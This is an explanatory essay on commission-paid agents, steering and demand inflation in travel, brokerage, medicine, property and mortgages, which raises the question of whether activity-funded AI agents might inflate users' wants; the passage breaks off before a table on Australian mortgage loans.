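# Commission-paid agents and whether AI agents will inflate what their users want

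## Agents, principals and the difference between serving a want and inflating it

In economics, an agent is a person or firm that acts or advises on behalf of someone else, called the principal. A broker who places an investor's orders is an agent, and so is a doctor who tells a patient which operation to have. The agent usually knows more than the principal about the matter and makes a living from it, so the two can want different things. Economists call the resulting difficulties the principal–agent problem. One version concerns agents who earn more when their principals do more, for example by selling sooner, trading more often, borrowing more or accepting more treatment.

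Lawyers use the word "agent" more narrowly. In law, an agent acts under the principal's authority and owes the principal a duty of loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that part of this duty is that all the benefits of the agent's actions go to the principal. A car mechanic normally owes a driver no such duty, but a driver who asks the mechanic what the car needs is relying on an agent in the economist's sense, which is the sense that matters here.

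An AI agent is a program that advises a user or acts for them, for instance by comparing hotels and booking one. The financial interest belongs to its operator, the company that runs the program and receives the revenue. Not every AI agent works for its user. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) distinguishes an assistant that compares brands for a buyer from an openly commercial agent that a merchant runs to sell.

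### How agents earn their money

Suppose a couple ask a travel agent to arrange a week in Lisbon, and the hotel charges €150 a night and pays the agent a 10% commission. The agent earns €105 if they stay seven nights and €150 if they stay ten. The agent advises them on how long to stay and earns €15 more for every night they add, though nothing in this arrangement obliges the agent to do anything wrong.

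This kind of pay is activity-based, meaning it rises as the principal does more. Commission is the best-known of several forms, which reward different things.

| Basis of pay | Typical agent | What raises the agent's income |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of price | Estate agent, travel agent | A completed deal, and a larger one |
| Fee per trade | Stockbroker | More frequent trading |
| Fee per service | Doctor, dentist, repair shop | More treatments or repairs |
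| Hourly fee | Lawyer, some financial planners | More hours of work |
| Share of assets | Investment adviser | More money in the client's account |
| Flat fee | Planner with a fixed charge | Nothing the client decides |

Every basis in the table except the flat fee is activity-based. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (2019) requires brokers and investment advisers to give ordinary investors a short summary of fees and conflicts of interest, and its instructions include sample wording for disclosing these incentives. A broker might tell clients that more trades mean higher charges, which gives the firm an incentive to encourage frequent trading. An adviser who charges a percentage of assets might disclose an incentive to encourage clients to add money to their accounts. This adviser gains nothing directly from frequent trading, but loses income when a client withdraws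 savings to pay off a mortgage.

Real agents often mix these bases. Almost all American investment advisers charge at least some clients a percentage of their assets, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Choice of Financial Adviser Can Dramatically Affect Retirement Savings* (2022), and those who serve people with less than $1 million are also likely to charge fixed and hourly fees. In the survey behind Host Agency Reviews' *How Do Travel Agents Make Money?*, about 63% of travel advisers said they charge fees, and the site says the usual sequence is a possible fee from the traveller, then a commission from the supplier. Adding a fee to the commission does not change the €15 a night.

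### Steering and demand inflation

Suppose two Lisbon hotels suit the couple equally well and cost the same, but one pays the agent a 15% commission and the other 10%. The agent recommends the first because it pays more. This is steering, in which the agent moves the principal to an option that pays the agent more without changing the total amount bought. The couple still get a week in Lisbon for €1,050. Steering may leave the principal a little worse off, if the other option was better, or no worse off, as here.

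Demand inflation is a different kind of influence, in which the agent gets the principal to buy sooner, more often or in larger amounts, or to buy something they would not otherwise have wanted. An estate agent talks a family into selling this spring when they had meant to wait two years. A broker's phone calls turn an investor who traded once a year into one who trades every month. A mortgage broker persuades a buyer who needs $250,000 to borrow $300,000. A travel agent sells a cruise to people who were content to spend August at home. If they had no desire for a cruise before the agent influenced them, this last case is want creation, the most extreme form of demand inflation. Economists dispute whether want creation exists.

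Some pushes both steer and inflate demand. An agent who moves the couple to a hotel at €220 a night changes where they stay and how much they spend. The extra spending counts as demand inflation, and only the change of hotel as steering.

Steering and demand inflation are different problems, and a rule that prevents the first can leave the second untouched. Mortgage regulation in the United States is an example. The Federal Reserve's 2010 rule bans paying mortgage brokers and loan officers according to any term of a loan except the amount of credit. The Federal Reserve's *Compliance Guide to Small Entities* describes a companion ban on steering borrowers to a loan that pays the broker more, unless the loan is in the borrower's interest. Under these rules, a broker gains nothing by placing a client in a loan with a higher interest rate but can still gain from a bigger loan. Likewise, if every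 hotel in Lisbon paid 10%, the travel agent would have no reason to prefer one over another at the same price, but would still have a strong reason to suggest a tenth night.

### The flat-fee benchmark

Agents often increase demand by doing their jobs well. A doctor who diagnoses high blood pressure creates demand for medication. A travel agent who tells a couple that the palaces at Sintra are an easy day trip from Lisbon may well lead them to add a night, and they would be annoyed to learn about Sintra only after coming home. Demand inflation shouldn't be defined to include every increase in demand, because that would count useful advice as inflation.

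An agent inflates a want when it raises the principal's demand above the flat-fee benchmark, which is what the same principal would choose with advice from an equally informed agent whose pay did not depend on the choice. The principal must be the same because people differ, and a trip that suits one couple may be miserable for another. The agent must be equally informed because otherwise any demand created by informing the principal, as with the news about Sintra, would count as inflation.

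Health economists reached a similar standard while arguing about whether doctors create demand for their own services. *Physician-Induced Demand* (Johnson, 2014) uses the economist Thomas McGuire's definition, under which a doctor induces demand by influencing it "against the physician's interpretation of the best interests of the patient". Moving a patient towards the best treatment for them does not count, and Johnson calls it one of a physician's responsibilities. A doctor can also decide how much care to give without inducing demand. *Supplier-induced demand vs. supply-sensitive care*, an Incidental Economist blog post on Victor Fuchs's 1978 study of surgeons, repeats his point that the doctor may choose the same quantity a fully informed patient would have chosen.

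McGuire's definition and the flat-fee benchmark give different results when an agent sincerely believes in the inflated advice. After twenty years of commissions, a travel agent might honestly believe that everybody is happier with ten nights. This agent's advice never goes against the agent's own view of the client's interests, so there is no inducement by McGuire's definition. But if an equally informed planner on a fixed fee would have left the couple at seven nights, the extra three still count as inflation under the flat-fee benchmark. Because the benchmark compares choices and not beliefs, it is more usable for software, where it is unclear what believing something would amount to. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), which applies principal–agent theory to AI agents that hold their users' private information, similarly assumes no intentions on the agent's part and measures only how recommendations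 vary with the agent's inputs.

Nobody can observe this benchmark. Johnson says a researcher would ideally record the amount of care the doctor thinks best for the patient and treat any difference from the actual amount as inducement. But too many of the relevant facts about patients and doctors are hidden, so economists have had to look for indirect evidence.

One can't just ask an agent who charges a flat fee either, because a fixed payment creates a bias towards doing too little. In the studies that Johnson reviews, doctors who receive a set sum per patient, whatever treatment they give, spend less time with patients and provide less care, though some of the care they leave out may have been excessive. A travel planner who has already been paid €200 might not bother to mention Sintra. The imagined adviser in the benchmark is as diligent as the commission agent, but a real adviser on a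 flat fee may not be.

In theory, equal profit on every repair comes closer to the flat-fee benchmark. In Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's *Credence goods in the literature* (2020), a mechanic can fix a leaking car with either a new gasket or a whole new cooler. If the profit is the same on both, the mechanic has no reason to recommend the wrong one. But every customer in that model arrives with a real fault. Equal profit doesn't stop a mechanic from inventing a fault in a sound car, since either repair pays better than sending the driver home. To match the flat-fee benchmark, the mechanic would have to earn as much from telling a driver that the car needs no repair as from selling one.

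### A longer trip that the clients love

Suppose the travel agent tells the couple that a week is too short for Lisbon. They book ten nights, spend €450 more on the room, and come home delighted. Their delight alone doesn't settle whether the agent served what they wanted or inflated it.

The couple's enjoyment of the longer trip doesn't by itself show whether the agent served what they wanted or inflated it. If they had said that they hate rushing, and a planner on a fixed fee would also have recommended ten nights, then the longer trip was good service and the agent happened to earn another €45 from it. Suppose instead that the planner would have told them that seven nights cover everything on their list, that ten would be pleasant, and that the difference is €450, and they would then have chosen seven. In this version the agent inflated their demand by three nights, even though they enjoyed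 all three. They are equally happy in both versions, and in neither can they see the weekend away in October that the €450 would have bought.

The view that an agent who leaves clients glad has done them no wrong has some merit, and it is a reason to treat influence and harm as separate questions. Labelle, Stoddart and Rice (1994) separated them for medicine in *A re-examination of the meaning and importance of supplier-induced demand*. They complained that two decades of work had scarcely examined how inducement affects patients' health, and built a framework that covers both how effective the treatment is and how well the doctor serves as the patient's agent. On that view, the second couple's agent served them poorly even though they had a good holiday. Their approval is also rather weak evidence that the agent did them no wrong, because most people who spend three extra days in Lisbon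 will be pleased they did, whoever suggested it and for whatever reason.

The travel trade seems to understand this. In *Rethinking Professional Fees*, published by WTAAA, an international alliance of travel agents' associations, Walter Schut of the Dutch association ANVR offers clients the line "If you pay a fee, I work for you", and warns that an agent whose only income comes from suppliers may not serve them best. Schut is arguing for fees, so he isn't neutral, but the income he warns about is his own industry's usual source.

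### Why clients cannot police the agent

Buyers can judge some goods before they pay, such as a shirt, and others after using them, such as a restaurant meal. With a credence good, the buyer cannot tell even afterwards whether it was needed. Repairs and medical treatment are the standard examples. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out that the customer can see that the car runs again, but not whether a smaller repair would have been enough. Emons's *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of brake shoes. The new ones work just as well whether the garage replaced the old ones too early or on time. A customer who sees no sign that anything went wrong has no reason to complain or warn the neighbours, so concern for reputation does little to stop sellers from overselling.

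Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish three ways an expert can cheat. Undertreatment is doing too little to solve the problem, overtreatment is doing more than the problem requires, and overcharging is billing for work the expert never did. They start from the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the old part in the trunk. A mechanic whose customer cannot see the work will prefer to do the small repair and bill for the large one, because a needless large repair costs parts and labour. Once the customer can check what the mechanic did, the false bill is no longer possible, and the needless repair becomes the profitable fraud. Checking the work therefore protects against overcharging, but overtreatment, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also call supplier-induced demand, can still occur when the invoice is accurate. The old part helps against overtreatment only if the customer can tell that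 it was still good.

The problem arises when one party both diagnoses a need and profits from meeting it. Dranove (1988), in *Demand Inducement and the Physician/Patient Relationship*, argues that this double role gives doctors an incentive to recommend treatments that cost more than they are worth, and uses doctor and patient as a model for any expert and client. In his model, how far the doctor goes depends partly on how well the patient can diagnose the problem compared with the doctor. One old remedy is to separate the two roles. Dulleck and Kerschbamer interpret the separation of doctors from pharmacies as a way to stop the person who prescribes a drug from profiting from its sale.

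A holiday is mostly a simpler purchase than an operation. The couple know whether the bed was comfortable. It is harder for them to tell whether they needed ten nights, and in that respect the trip is like a credence good, because they didn't also take a shorter holiday to compare it with.

### The question for AI agents

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) notes that language models are spreading quickly through fields where credence goods are common. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the problem of how such agents should fill in the preferences their users leave unstated. If an operator's revenue grows with transactions, advertising or usage, will its AI agent fill those gaps with more than the same user would have chosen on flat-fee advice, and could anyone tell if it did?

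## Why pay that grows with activity rewards raising demand

Every agent on activity-based pay has a reason to raise demand, but some push their clients much harder than others. A small model of a stockbroker helps explain why. The broker earns a commission each time a client trades, and can spend a few hours a week phoning clients with reasons to trade. Clients would make some trades even if they paid a flat fee for advice, and the model covers only the trades that the calls add.

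### How hard a broker pushes

In this example, the broker earns a commission of m = $30 a trade, and an hour of calls produces a = 2 extra trades. Each hour also loses the broker r = $20 in future business, because a few clients get annoyed and leave. The calls are tiring too, and most people feel some discomfort at talking others into things they don't need. Both get worse as the hours go on, so s hours cost the broker k·s²/2. With k = 10, the first hour costs $5 and the fourth costs $35.

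The broker's gain from s hours of calls is therefore

a·m·s − k·s²/2 − r·s

Another hour always brings in a·m, which is $60. It costs r plus k·s, and the second part grows with the hours already worked. The broker does best by stopping where the two are equal:

s* = (a·m − r) / k

If that comes out negative, the broker makes no calls. Here it is (60 − 20)/10, or four hours, which adds eight trades.

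| Hours of calls | Extra trades | Effort and conscience | Lost future business | Net gain at $30 a trade | Net gain at $15 a trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 2 | $5 | $20 | $35 | $5 |
| 2 | 4 | $20 | $40 | $60 | $0 |
| 3 | 6 | $45 | $60 | $75 | −$15 |
| 4 | 8 | $80 | $80 | $80 | −$40 |
| 5 | 10 | $125 | $100 | $75 | −$75 |

If the brokerage halves the commission to $15, the broker's best choice falls to one hour of calls and two extra trades. Inflated demand falls to a quarter of its earlier level because each hour of calls still loses the broker $20 of business. An hour used to earn $40 after that loss and now earns $10. If the calls never drove anyone away, r would be zero and halving the commission would halve the hours, from six to three.

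At a commission of $10 or less, the broker stops calling. Even a broker with no conscience would stop at the full $30 if r exceeds a·m, for instance if an hour of calls loses $70 of future business. So reputation alone can in principle prevent demand inflation, though r is low for credence goods, where clients rarely notice overselling.

The numbers are invented, but economists' models of doctors have the same parts. Pauly (1980), in *Physician Information and the Consumer's Demand for Care*, reasons that if patients believed everything they heard, only the doctor's scruples would limit demand, and that patients add a second limit through how they react to advice and whom they visit. He didn't think the scruples were absolute. In a line that The Incidental Economist's *Physician behavior and demand inducement* quotes, he says that doctors prefer to tell the truth but are "willing to surrender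 some accuracy for some amount of money income". (For an AI agent, k depends on training and need not include anything like a conscience.)

A constant r is probably too simple. *The Physician Labor Market in a Managed Care-Dominated Environment* (Hirth and Chernew, 1999) presents a model in which patients leave at an increasing rate as the doctor gets more aggressive. Past some point the overtreatment is so blatant that the doctor loses more work from departing patients than they gain by overtreating those who stay. A doctor who dislikes overtreating stops before that point.

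### When a pay cut makes the agent push harder

In the broker's case, a lower commission always means fewer calls because the example assumes that an extra dollar matters as much to a poor broker as to a rich one. McGuire and Pauly (1991) drop this assumption in their model of how doctors respond to fee changes, so a fee cut has two effects. The substitution effect is the same as in the broker's case, where pushing treatment pays less, so the doctor does less of it. The income effect works in the opposite direction, because the cut makes the doctor poorer, and a poorer doctor is more willing to do unpleasant things for money.

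The broker's formula can include this if v is the value to the broker of an extra dollar, set to 1 before the cut. The commission and the lost business are both money, so the best number of hours becomes v·(a·m − r)/k. After the commission falls to $15, this equals v. The broker would then make more calls than before only if an extra dollar were worth more than four times as much to them, which seems unlikely for a broker who isn't facing ruin. For a cut from $30 to $27, however, an extra dollar would only have to be worth about 18% more.

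The broker's loss from the cut depends mainly on how many trades clients would have made anyway. If they would have made a hundred a week, halving the commission takes away $1,500 a week. If trading is a sideline, the broker hardly notices the loss but still sees that an hour of calls pays less. The income effect should therefore outweigh the substitution effect only when the fee supplies a large part of the agent's living.

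Two studies that Johnson reviews fit this. Yip (1998) studied heart and chest surgeons after Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, cut their fees. Medicare patients were a large part of their work. The surgeons operated more, recovered on average 70% of the lost income, and responded most where the cut had reduced their income most. They also operated more on privately insured patients, whose fees Medicare doesn't set. Theory clearly predicts this increase, because those operations paid as well as before and the surgeons had lost income. Gruber and colleagues (1999) studied caesarean sections under Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, which supplied only a small part of the doctors' work. A 10% higher fee led to 8.4% more caesareans among Medicaid patients, as the substitution effect implies. This is weaker evidence of inducement, because doctors might favour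 better-paid procedures even if patients were fully informed.

In the extreme case, a doctor has a target income and provides extra treatment to make up any shortfall, whatever the fee. McGuire (2000), in *Physician agency*, rejects that strict version. But even a milder income effect means that cutting commissions won't necessarily reduce overselling.

An agent who loses clients, unlike one whose fee is cut, still earns as much from each service. Hirth and Chernew studied American doctors who were losing patients to health plans that restrict which doctors patients can see. Lower income and more free time both encouraged these doctors to push services on their remaining patients, and there was no drop in the fee per service to discourage them. In Hirth and Chernew's model, most such doctors treat their remaining patients more intensively, even when the income effect is weak, until further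 pushing would drive away more business than it creates. An agent with too few clients may therefore be a greater risk to each of them than a busy agent on the same commission.

### A small share of the gain

A percentage commission can also make an agent do too little. Suppose an estate agent personally keeps 1.5% of the price of a house, or $4,500 on a $300,000 sale. Ten more hours of showings would raise the price by $10,000, and the agent values those hours at $50 each. The owner would gain $9,850 after commission, but the agent would earn only $150 for $500 worth of work, so the agent won't do the extra showings.

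This agent will generally work another hour only if it adds more than $3,333 to the price, because the agent's 1.5% share of $3,333 is $50. Owner and agent together would be better off if the agent kept working as long as each hour added more than $50. The agent also collects nearly all of the $4,500 from any sale at a decent price, and so has good reason to tell the owner to accept the first reasonable offer. Economists have tested these predictions by studying how agents sell their own homes.

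Extra activity is not always inflated demand, because clients may have been getting too little to begin with. *Physician agency and patient survival* examines a change in Medicare fees after which doctors gave more chemotherapy. The extra treatment lengthened the median life expectancy of lung cancer patients by about 18%, so at least some of it was care that patients had needed and not received, rather than inducement.

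### Finding customers and advising them

The broker in the model is self-employed, but many agents work for a firm that sets their pay. *Misselling through Agents* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009) explains why such a firm often won't insist on honest advice, even when it bears some of the consequences of misselling, such as fines and angry customers.

The salesperson has two jobs, to find a customer and then to judge whether the product suits that customer. The firm pays a salary, which the salesperson keeps if there is no sale, and adds a commission if there is one. If the firm discovers that a sale was unsuitable, the salesperson gets nothing.

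Suppose the salary is $1,000 and the firm discovers half of all unsuitable sales. With a $250 commission, the salesperson recommends buying only if there is at least a 60% chance that the product suits the customer. At exactly 60%, the salesperson has a 20% chance of losing both salary and commission and an 80% chance of keeping $1,250. That averages $1,000, the same as the salesperson would earn by advising against the purchase. A $500 commission lowers the threshold to 33%, and with a $1,000 commission the salesperson recommends the product to everyone.

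The firm might prefer the $250 commission, but it also needs people to go out and find customers. It can't tell a salesperson who stayed home all week from one who found a customer and honestly advised them not to buy. Both come back without a sale, so it pays them the same salary. To make searching worthwhile, the firm has to pay much more for a sale than for no sale, and that gap also tempts the salesperson to give bad advice. Raising salary and commission together would protect the advice, but it is expensive, so the firm tolerates more unsuitable sales than an owner who did the selling would. Inderst and Ottaviani find that advice gets worse as customers become harder to find, for example when the firm is new to a market. It improves when the firm gets better at catching unsuitable sales or faces larger penalties for them.

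### Why advice looks free

Clients could remove much of the temptation by paying for advice themselves, but few do. In a survey of about six thousand Europeans who had recently bought financial products, only around 5% of those who used an adviser or broker reported paying a direct fee. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011) cite this survey in *How (not) to pay for advice* and offer an explanation of why direct fees are so rare.

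In their model, an adviser estimates the probability q that a product suits the client, who can then buy it or not. The adviser earns a commission t if the client buys. If the client makes the wrong choice either way, the adviser bears a cost ρ, which might be a fine, lost business or a bad conscience. Recommending the purchase gives the adviser t minus a (1 − q) chance of paying ρ, and advising against it carries a q chance of paying ρ. The adviser therefore recommends buying whenever q is above

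q* = 1/2 − t/(2ρ)

Without a commission, the adviser recommends the product only when it is more likely than not to suit the client. If a wrong choice costs the adviser $1,000, a $400 commission lowers that threshold from 50% to 30%. Clients whose chance of a good match is between 30% and 50% now buy a product that an adviser on a flat fee would have advised against. Once the commission reaches $1,000, the adviser recommends the product to everyone.

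Some clients trust the adviser completely and assume that the threshold is one half whatever the commission. Suppose such a client expects a 30% chance of hearing "buy". The seller and the adviser offer to take $30 off the advice fee and add $100 to the price of the product. The client sees this as an even swap, since 30% of $100 is $30. But the higher price pays for a higher commission, which raises the true chance of hearing "buy" to, say, 50%. On average the client pays $50 more for the product and saves $30 on the fee. The $20 difference goes to the seller and the adviser, minus whatever the additional unsuitable sales cost them. Repeating the swap is profitable, so they continue until the fee is zero. The advice then looks free, but the client is worse off than with no advice.

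Wary clients infer the commission from the product's price, even when they can't see it, and trust the advice less. Biased advice then only lowers what they are willing to pay, so the seller does best to charge no more than cost for the product and pay no commission. The adviser charges clients a flat fee, passes most of it to the seller, and gives unbiased advice.

Wary clients can protect trusting ones too, if enough clients are wary and the seller must make everyone the same offer. If the seller can offer both contracts, each group picks its own and trusting clients lose that protection. Competition helps by pushing down both prices and commissions, but trusting clients remain more profitable, so firms have little reason to educate them. Such trust seems to be common. More than half of the people in the European survey thought that their adviser, or the seller's own staff, gave completely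 independent advice.

Commissions can also pay for advice when clients are wary. The good outcome for wary clients requires the adviser to pay the seller, and many advisers have neither the capital nor the long relationship for that. Without such payments, the seller can profit only through the price, so it pays commissions even when every client is wary. The advice is then biased, though less so than with trusting clients. Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Financial Advice*, add that some clients may dislike a fee, which is a certain loss, more than a commission, which they pay only if they buy.

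Commissions can improve advice. If a specialised product suits only 30% of clients, an adviser without a commission will usually advise against it and has little reason to study each client's circumstances. An adviser who earns a $400 commission and loses $1,000 for wrong advice starts out undecided. That adviser investigates hardest, because anything learned about the client could change the recommendation. As the commission rises above $400, the adviser investigates less, increasingly expecting to recommend the product anyway. Inderst and Ottaviani conclude that for such products the best commission for wary clients is above zero, even though it biases the advice. Banning the commission would remove the bias, but the adviser would also do less to find out who needs the product.

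## A percentage of the deal: property, mortgage and talent agents

An estate agent who keeps 1.5% of the price has little reason to hold out for a better offer. But when agents sell their own houses, they keep nearly all the gain from waiting. If commission distorts their advice, their clients' houses should sell faster, and for less, than their own.

### How agents sell their own houses

Levitt and Syverson (2005), in *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, tested this on 98,038 sales of single-family homes in 34 Chicago suburbs between 1992 and 2002. Estate agents owned about 3,300 of the houses. These sold for an average of $48,445 more than other houses on the same block, mostly because they were larger and newer. After adjusting for size, age, style and dozens of other features, including words in the advertisement such as "granite" and "handyman", Levitt and Syverson found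 that the agents' houses still sold for 3.7% more and took 9.5 days longer to sell. A slightly smaller share of them sold at all, as one would expect if their owners were more willing to refuse an offer.

Suppose the seller of a $300,000 house could get 3.7% more, or $11,100, for certain by waiting another week. NBER's *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?* (2005) calculates that the owner would keep $10,434 of it after a 6% commission, while the owner's agent would get about $167. The rest of the commission goes to the agent's firm and the buyer's side. A week of advertising and showings can easily cost an agent more than $167.

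The agents' houses sold more slowly, so their higher prices probably don't come from harder selling or from qualities that no database records. A nicer or better-marketed house ought to sell faster. Greater patience among agents is also unlikely to explain the gap, because a seller who knowingly turned down an extra 3.7% to avoid waiting 9.5 days would be discounting the future at about 140% a year, and few people are that impatient.

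Those arguments rule out each explanation on its own. It's harder to rule out a mixture, in which agents own slightly nicer houses and are also a little more patient. Levitt and Syverson answer that the gap was largest where agents had the greatest information advantage over their clients. It was 4.3% on blocks where the houses differed most and 2.3% on blocks where they were most alike and owners could learn a lot from a neighbour's sale. This evidence isn't decisive, because hidden differences in quality are probably also greater on the varied blocks.

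The change over time is better evidence. In 1992–1995, agents got 4.9% more for their own houses than for their clients' and waited over two weeks longer to sell. By 2000–2002, when sellers could look up local prices online, the gap had shrunk to 2.9% and two and a half days. If agents' houses had sold for more only because agents had better taste in kitchens, the gap presumably wouldn't have shrunk.

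Commission probably leads agents to hurry their clients. Selling sooner than one would on flat-fee advice is demand inflation, though ten days is a mild case, and the buyer gains what the seller loses. Everyone in the study had already put a house on the market. An agent has a much stronger incentive to talk a family into selling this spring when they had meant to wait two years, because the agent then earns a whole commission rather than an extra $167. Sales records don't include families' original plans, so we can't use them to tell how often this happens.

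### What a seller gets from a broker

Levitt and Syverson compare how agents sell clients' homes with how they sell their own. A homeowner may care more about how using an agent compares with selling alone. That is usually hard to measure, because American sellers have often needed a broker to get onto the Multiple Listing Service, the shared database agents use to find houses for buyers.

Stanford University's housing is an exception. The university owns the land under roughly 800 homes and lets only faculty and some senior staff buy them, and its housing office advertises every sale for free. *Do Real Estate Brokers Add Value When Listing Services Are Unbundled?* (Bernheim and Meer, 2008) studied 755 sales there between 1980 and 2008, of which 133 went through brokers on ordinary commissions. Brokered homes were bigger and better, and they sold for more. But comparisons of the same home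 sold at different times showed that using a broker lowered the price by 5.9% to 7.7%. The lower price and the commission together cost the average seller nearly $100,000. Brokers also seemed to sell homes faster, but the statistical evidence for that was weaker.

The sellers seem not to have known this. An early version of the paper circulated among Stanford homeowners in late 2006, and the share of sellers who used a broker fell from 59.5% that year to 28.6% the next.

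The Stanford figure does not apply to an ordinary town, because Stanford's buyers all belong to one small community and know where to look. Elsewhere, a broker may find buyers the owner would never have reached.

### Which houses a buyer gets to see

American buyers usually have an agent too, and until 2024 the seller normally decided what that agent would earn. The seller used the Multiple Listing Service to offer the buyer's agent a percentage of the sale price. Agents could see this offer before showing a client any houses, so they could favour houses with higher commissions.

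*Conflicts of Interest and the Realtor Commission Puzzle* (Barwick, Pathak and Wong, 2015) examined 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. Nine in ten offered the buyer's agent a commission of 2% or 2.5%. Houses that offered less than 2.5% were 5% less likely to sell and took 12% longer, but those that sold went for about the same price.

The sellers' own agents might have caused this by putting less work into low-commission listings. To check, Barwick and colleagues paired houses that the same agent had listed in the same year for nearly the same fee, but with different commissions for the buyer's side. The house with the lower buyer-side commission was still less likely to sell. Patient sellers might also tend to choose low commissions, but the pattern remained when the researchers compared different sales by the same seller.

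Barry, Fried and Hatfield (2025), in *Et Tu, Agent?*, looked for steering at an earlier stage, when the agent chooses which listings to forward. Buyers often look up a forwarded listing online, so a house that agents leave out should get fewer page views. They counted views on Redfin, a property website and brokerage, for 264,139 listings in more than thirty large American markets. Houses with low commissions got fewer views than similar houses, and the shortfall grew as the commission fell further below the local norm. Houses whose sellers offered less than 2% took 33% longer to sell, and in a typical market their risk of not selling was 75% higher.

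A seller who saves on commission may also spend less on presentation, which would reduce views of the listing too. Barry and colleagues adjust for the listing agent's characteristics, but the Massachusetts pairs address this problem better. Fried had also worked for REX, a brokerage that competed by charging less, though the data and code are public.

The industry denies that agents steer and gives three reasons. Agents have a legal duty to put their clients first. They depend on referrals, so an agent who hid good houses would lose business. And buyers can find houses on Redfin or Zillow without an agent's help.

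The duty means agents shouldn't steer, but it doesn't show that they don't. Referrals are a weak check, because buyers can't blame an agent for not showing them a house they never heard about. The argument about websites is more serious, since the Massachusetts data end in 2011, when far fewer people used such sites. But Barry and colleagues still found the pattern in commission data that became public only after a proposed legal settlement in late 2020. By then, the sites drew roughly ten times as many visitors.

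Both studies are about steering. A buyer steered away from one house generally buys another, so neither finding implies that agents get people to buy more housing. Steering can still be expensive for everyone, because it puts sellers who offer lower commissions at a disadvantage. Barwick and colleagues estimate that sellers who offered high commissions paid $4,455 more on average and sold 20 days sooner.

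### What the 2024 settlement changed

In 2023 a jury awarded $1.8 billion to home sellers who had sued several large brokerages and the National Association of Realtors, the main American estate agents' association. The association settled in 2024. *Appeals Court Affirms NAR Settlement, Effectively Ending Commission Lawsuit Saga* (Williams, 2026) reports that the association and the big brokerages agreed to pay more than $1 billion in total. Sellers may no longer advertise the commission for a buyer's agent on the Multiple Listing Service, and buyers must sign an agreement with their own agent. A federal appeals court upheld the settlement in August 2026.

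Commissions have barely moved since the settlement. Before it, they were mostly between 2% and 3%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis of over 40 million sales cited in Consumer Federation of America's *Escalating Housing Costs, Hidden Listings* (2026). Inman's *Buyer's Agent Commissions Rebound In Wake Of Settlement* (2025) gives the average buyer's agent commission as 2.51% in early 2023 and 2.36% in the third quarter of 2024, when the new rules took effect. A year later it had risen to 2.42%, according to WRE News' *Average Buyer's Agent Commission Up Slightly Since New NAR Rules* (2025). On a $400,000 house, the fall from 2.51% to 2.42% comes to $360.

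These averages come from Redfin's own listings and referrals, so they don't cover the whole market. Redfin's *The Average Buyer's Agent Commission has Risen Slightly Since New NAR Rules* links the recovery to slow sales, which gave buyers more bargaining power. Buyers of expensive homes did somewhat better. Commissions on homes between $500,000 and $1 million fell from 2.42% in early 2023 to 2.29% in early 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025). In December 2026, *A landmark lawsuit was supposed to help homebuyers save money* (Ostrowski, 2026) found that the promised savings still hadn't arrived.

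Like the American mortgage rules, the new rules could stop all steering and still leave agents a reason to inflate demand. An agent who gets 2.5% of the price, whichever house the buyer chooses, earns $1,250 more if the house costs $550,000 than if it costs $500,000.

### Whether buyers' agents raise budgets

Some evidence suggests that buyers spend more under an agent's influence, but it doesn't show that commission is the reason. The sociologist Max Besbris spent over two years following estate agents and their clients, mainly in expensive parts of New York City. *Home is Where the Money Is* reports that every buyer he studied eventually offered more than the maximum they had first named. Families buying at the median price went over by around $10,000 to $20,000, according to remarks by Besbris quoted on the podcast site iono.fm. Wealthier buyers exceeded their maximum by more.

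*How real estate agents manage homebuyer's emotions and reshape preferences* (Besbris, 2017) describes how agents influenced buyers. Some showed the house they thought most suitable second or third, before the buyer got tired, even if it cost a little too much. Others talked about how quickly homes were selling. One man told his agent that he wanted to take his time and find a home for the rest of his life. She kept mentioning how fast the market was moving, and when an apartment he liked sold within a week, she reminded him of her warnings. A few weeks later he made an offer on another home and said he was "kind of dazed" at how fast it had happened.

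He bought sooner than he had planned, and others paid more than they had planned, which looks like demand inflation. But Besbris had no comparison group of buyers who had no agent or paid one a flat fee. People shopping alone in Manhattan also discover that their budget won't buy what they hoped for. Some buyers name a low maximum because they expect an agent to push it up. In a market with many bidders, a good adviser on a flat fee might also tell a client to hurry.

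The commission on the extra spending is also a rather weak motive. At 2.5%, another $20,000 brings in $500, of which an agent who keeps 60% gets $300. The same agent gets $7,500 from the sale of a $500,000 house and nothing if the client gives up. An agent who persuades a client to bid higher probably cares more about securing the sale than about the $300. A sale is more likely when the seller accepts less or the buyer offers more, which may be why sellers' agents seem content with low prices while buyers' agents encourage high ones.

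Buyers may not notice the conflict. When one buyer in Besbris's study asked how her agent got paid, the agent told her not to worry, because the seller paid.

### Mortgage brokers and bigger loans

Mortgages make it easier to study how much people buy, because lenders record the size of every loan. The Australian financial regulator, ASIC, studied about 1.4 million home loans that 17 lenders made in 2012 and 2015. Around half of Australian borrowers used a broker and the rest went directly to a lender, so researchers can compare the two groups.

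Lenders pay Australian brokers a commission when the loan begins and a smaller "trail" commission each year, which shrinks as the client repays the loan. ASIC's *Review of mortgage broker remuneration* (2017) found that the average broker firm received 0.54% of the loan upfront and 0.14% a year. On a A$500,000 loan, that is $2,700 at the start and about $700 in the first year. If the broker persuades the client to borrow another $50,000, the firm gains $270 upfront and about $70 in the first year. At 6% interest over 30 years, the client pays about $58,000 in interest on the extra $50,000.

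A broker can gain more by steering borrowers to lenders that pay higher commissions. Commission rates commonly differed between lenders by at least 0.10 percentage points, which is worth $500 on a $500,000 loan. Brokers seem to respond to such differences. ASIC looked at lenders that had raised their commissions, mostly for a few months, and found that the value of loans reaching them through brokers rose to between 1.2 and 4.4 times its earlier level. One of those lenders had cut its interest rate at the same time, so the higher commission wasn't its only attraction.

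The loans differed in ways that would fit demand inflation. The table gives ASIC's averages for 2015 and the differences that remained after ASIC adjusted for variation between borrowers and, in some comparisons, between loans. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan as a share of the property's value. With an interest-only loan, the borrower pays only interest for the first few years.

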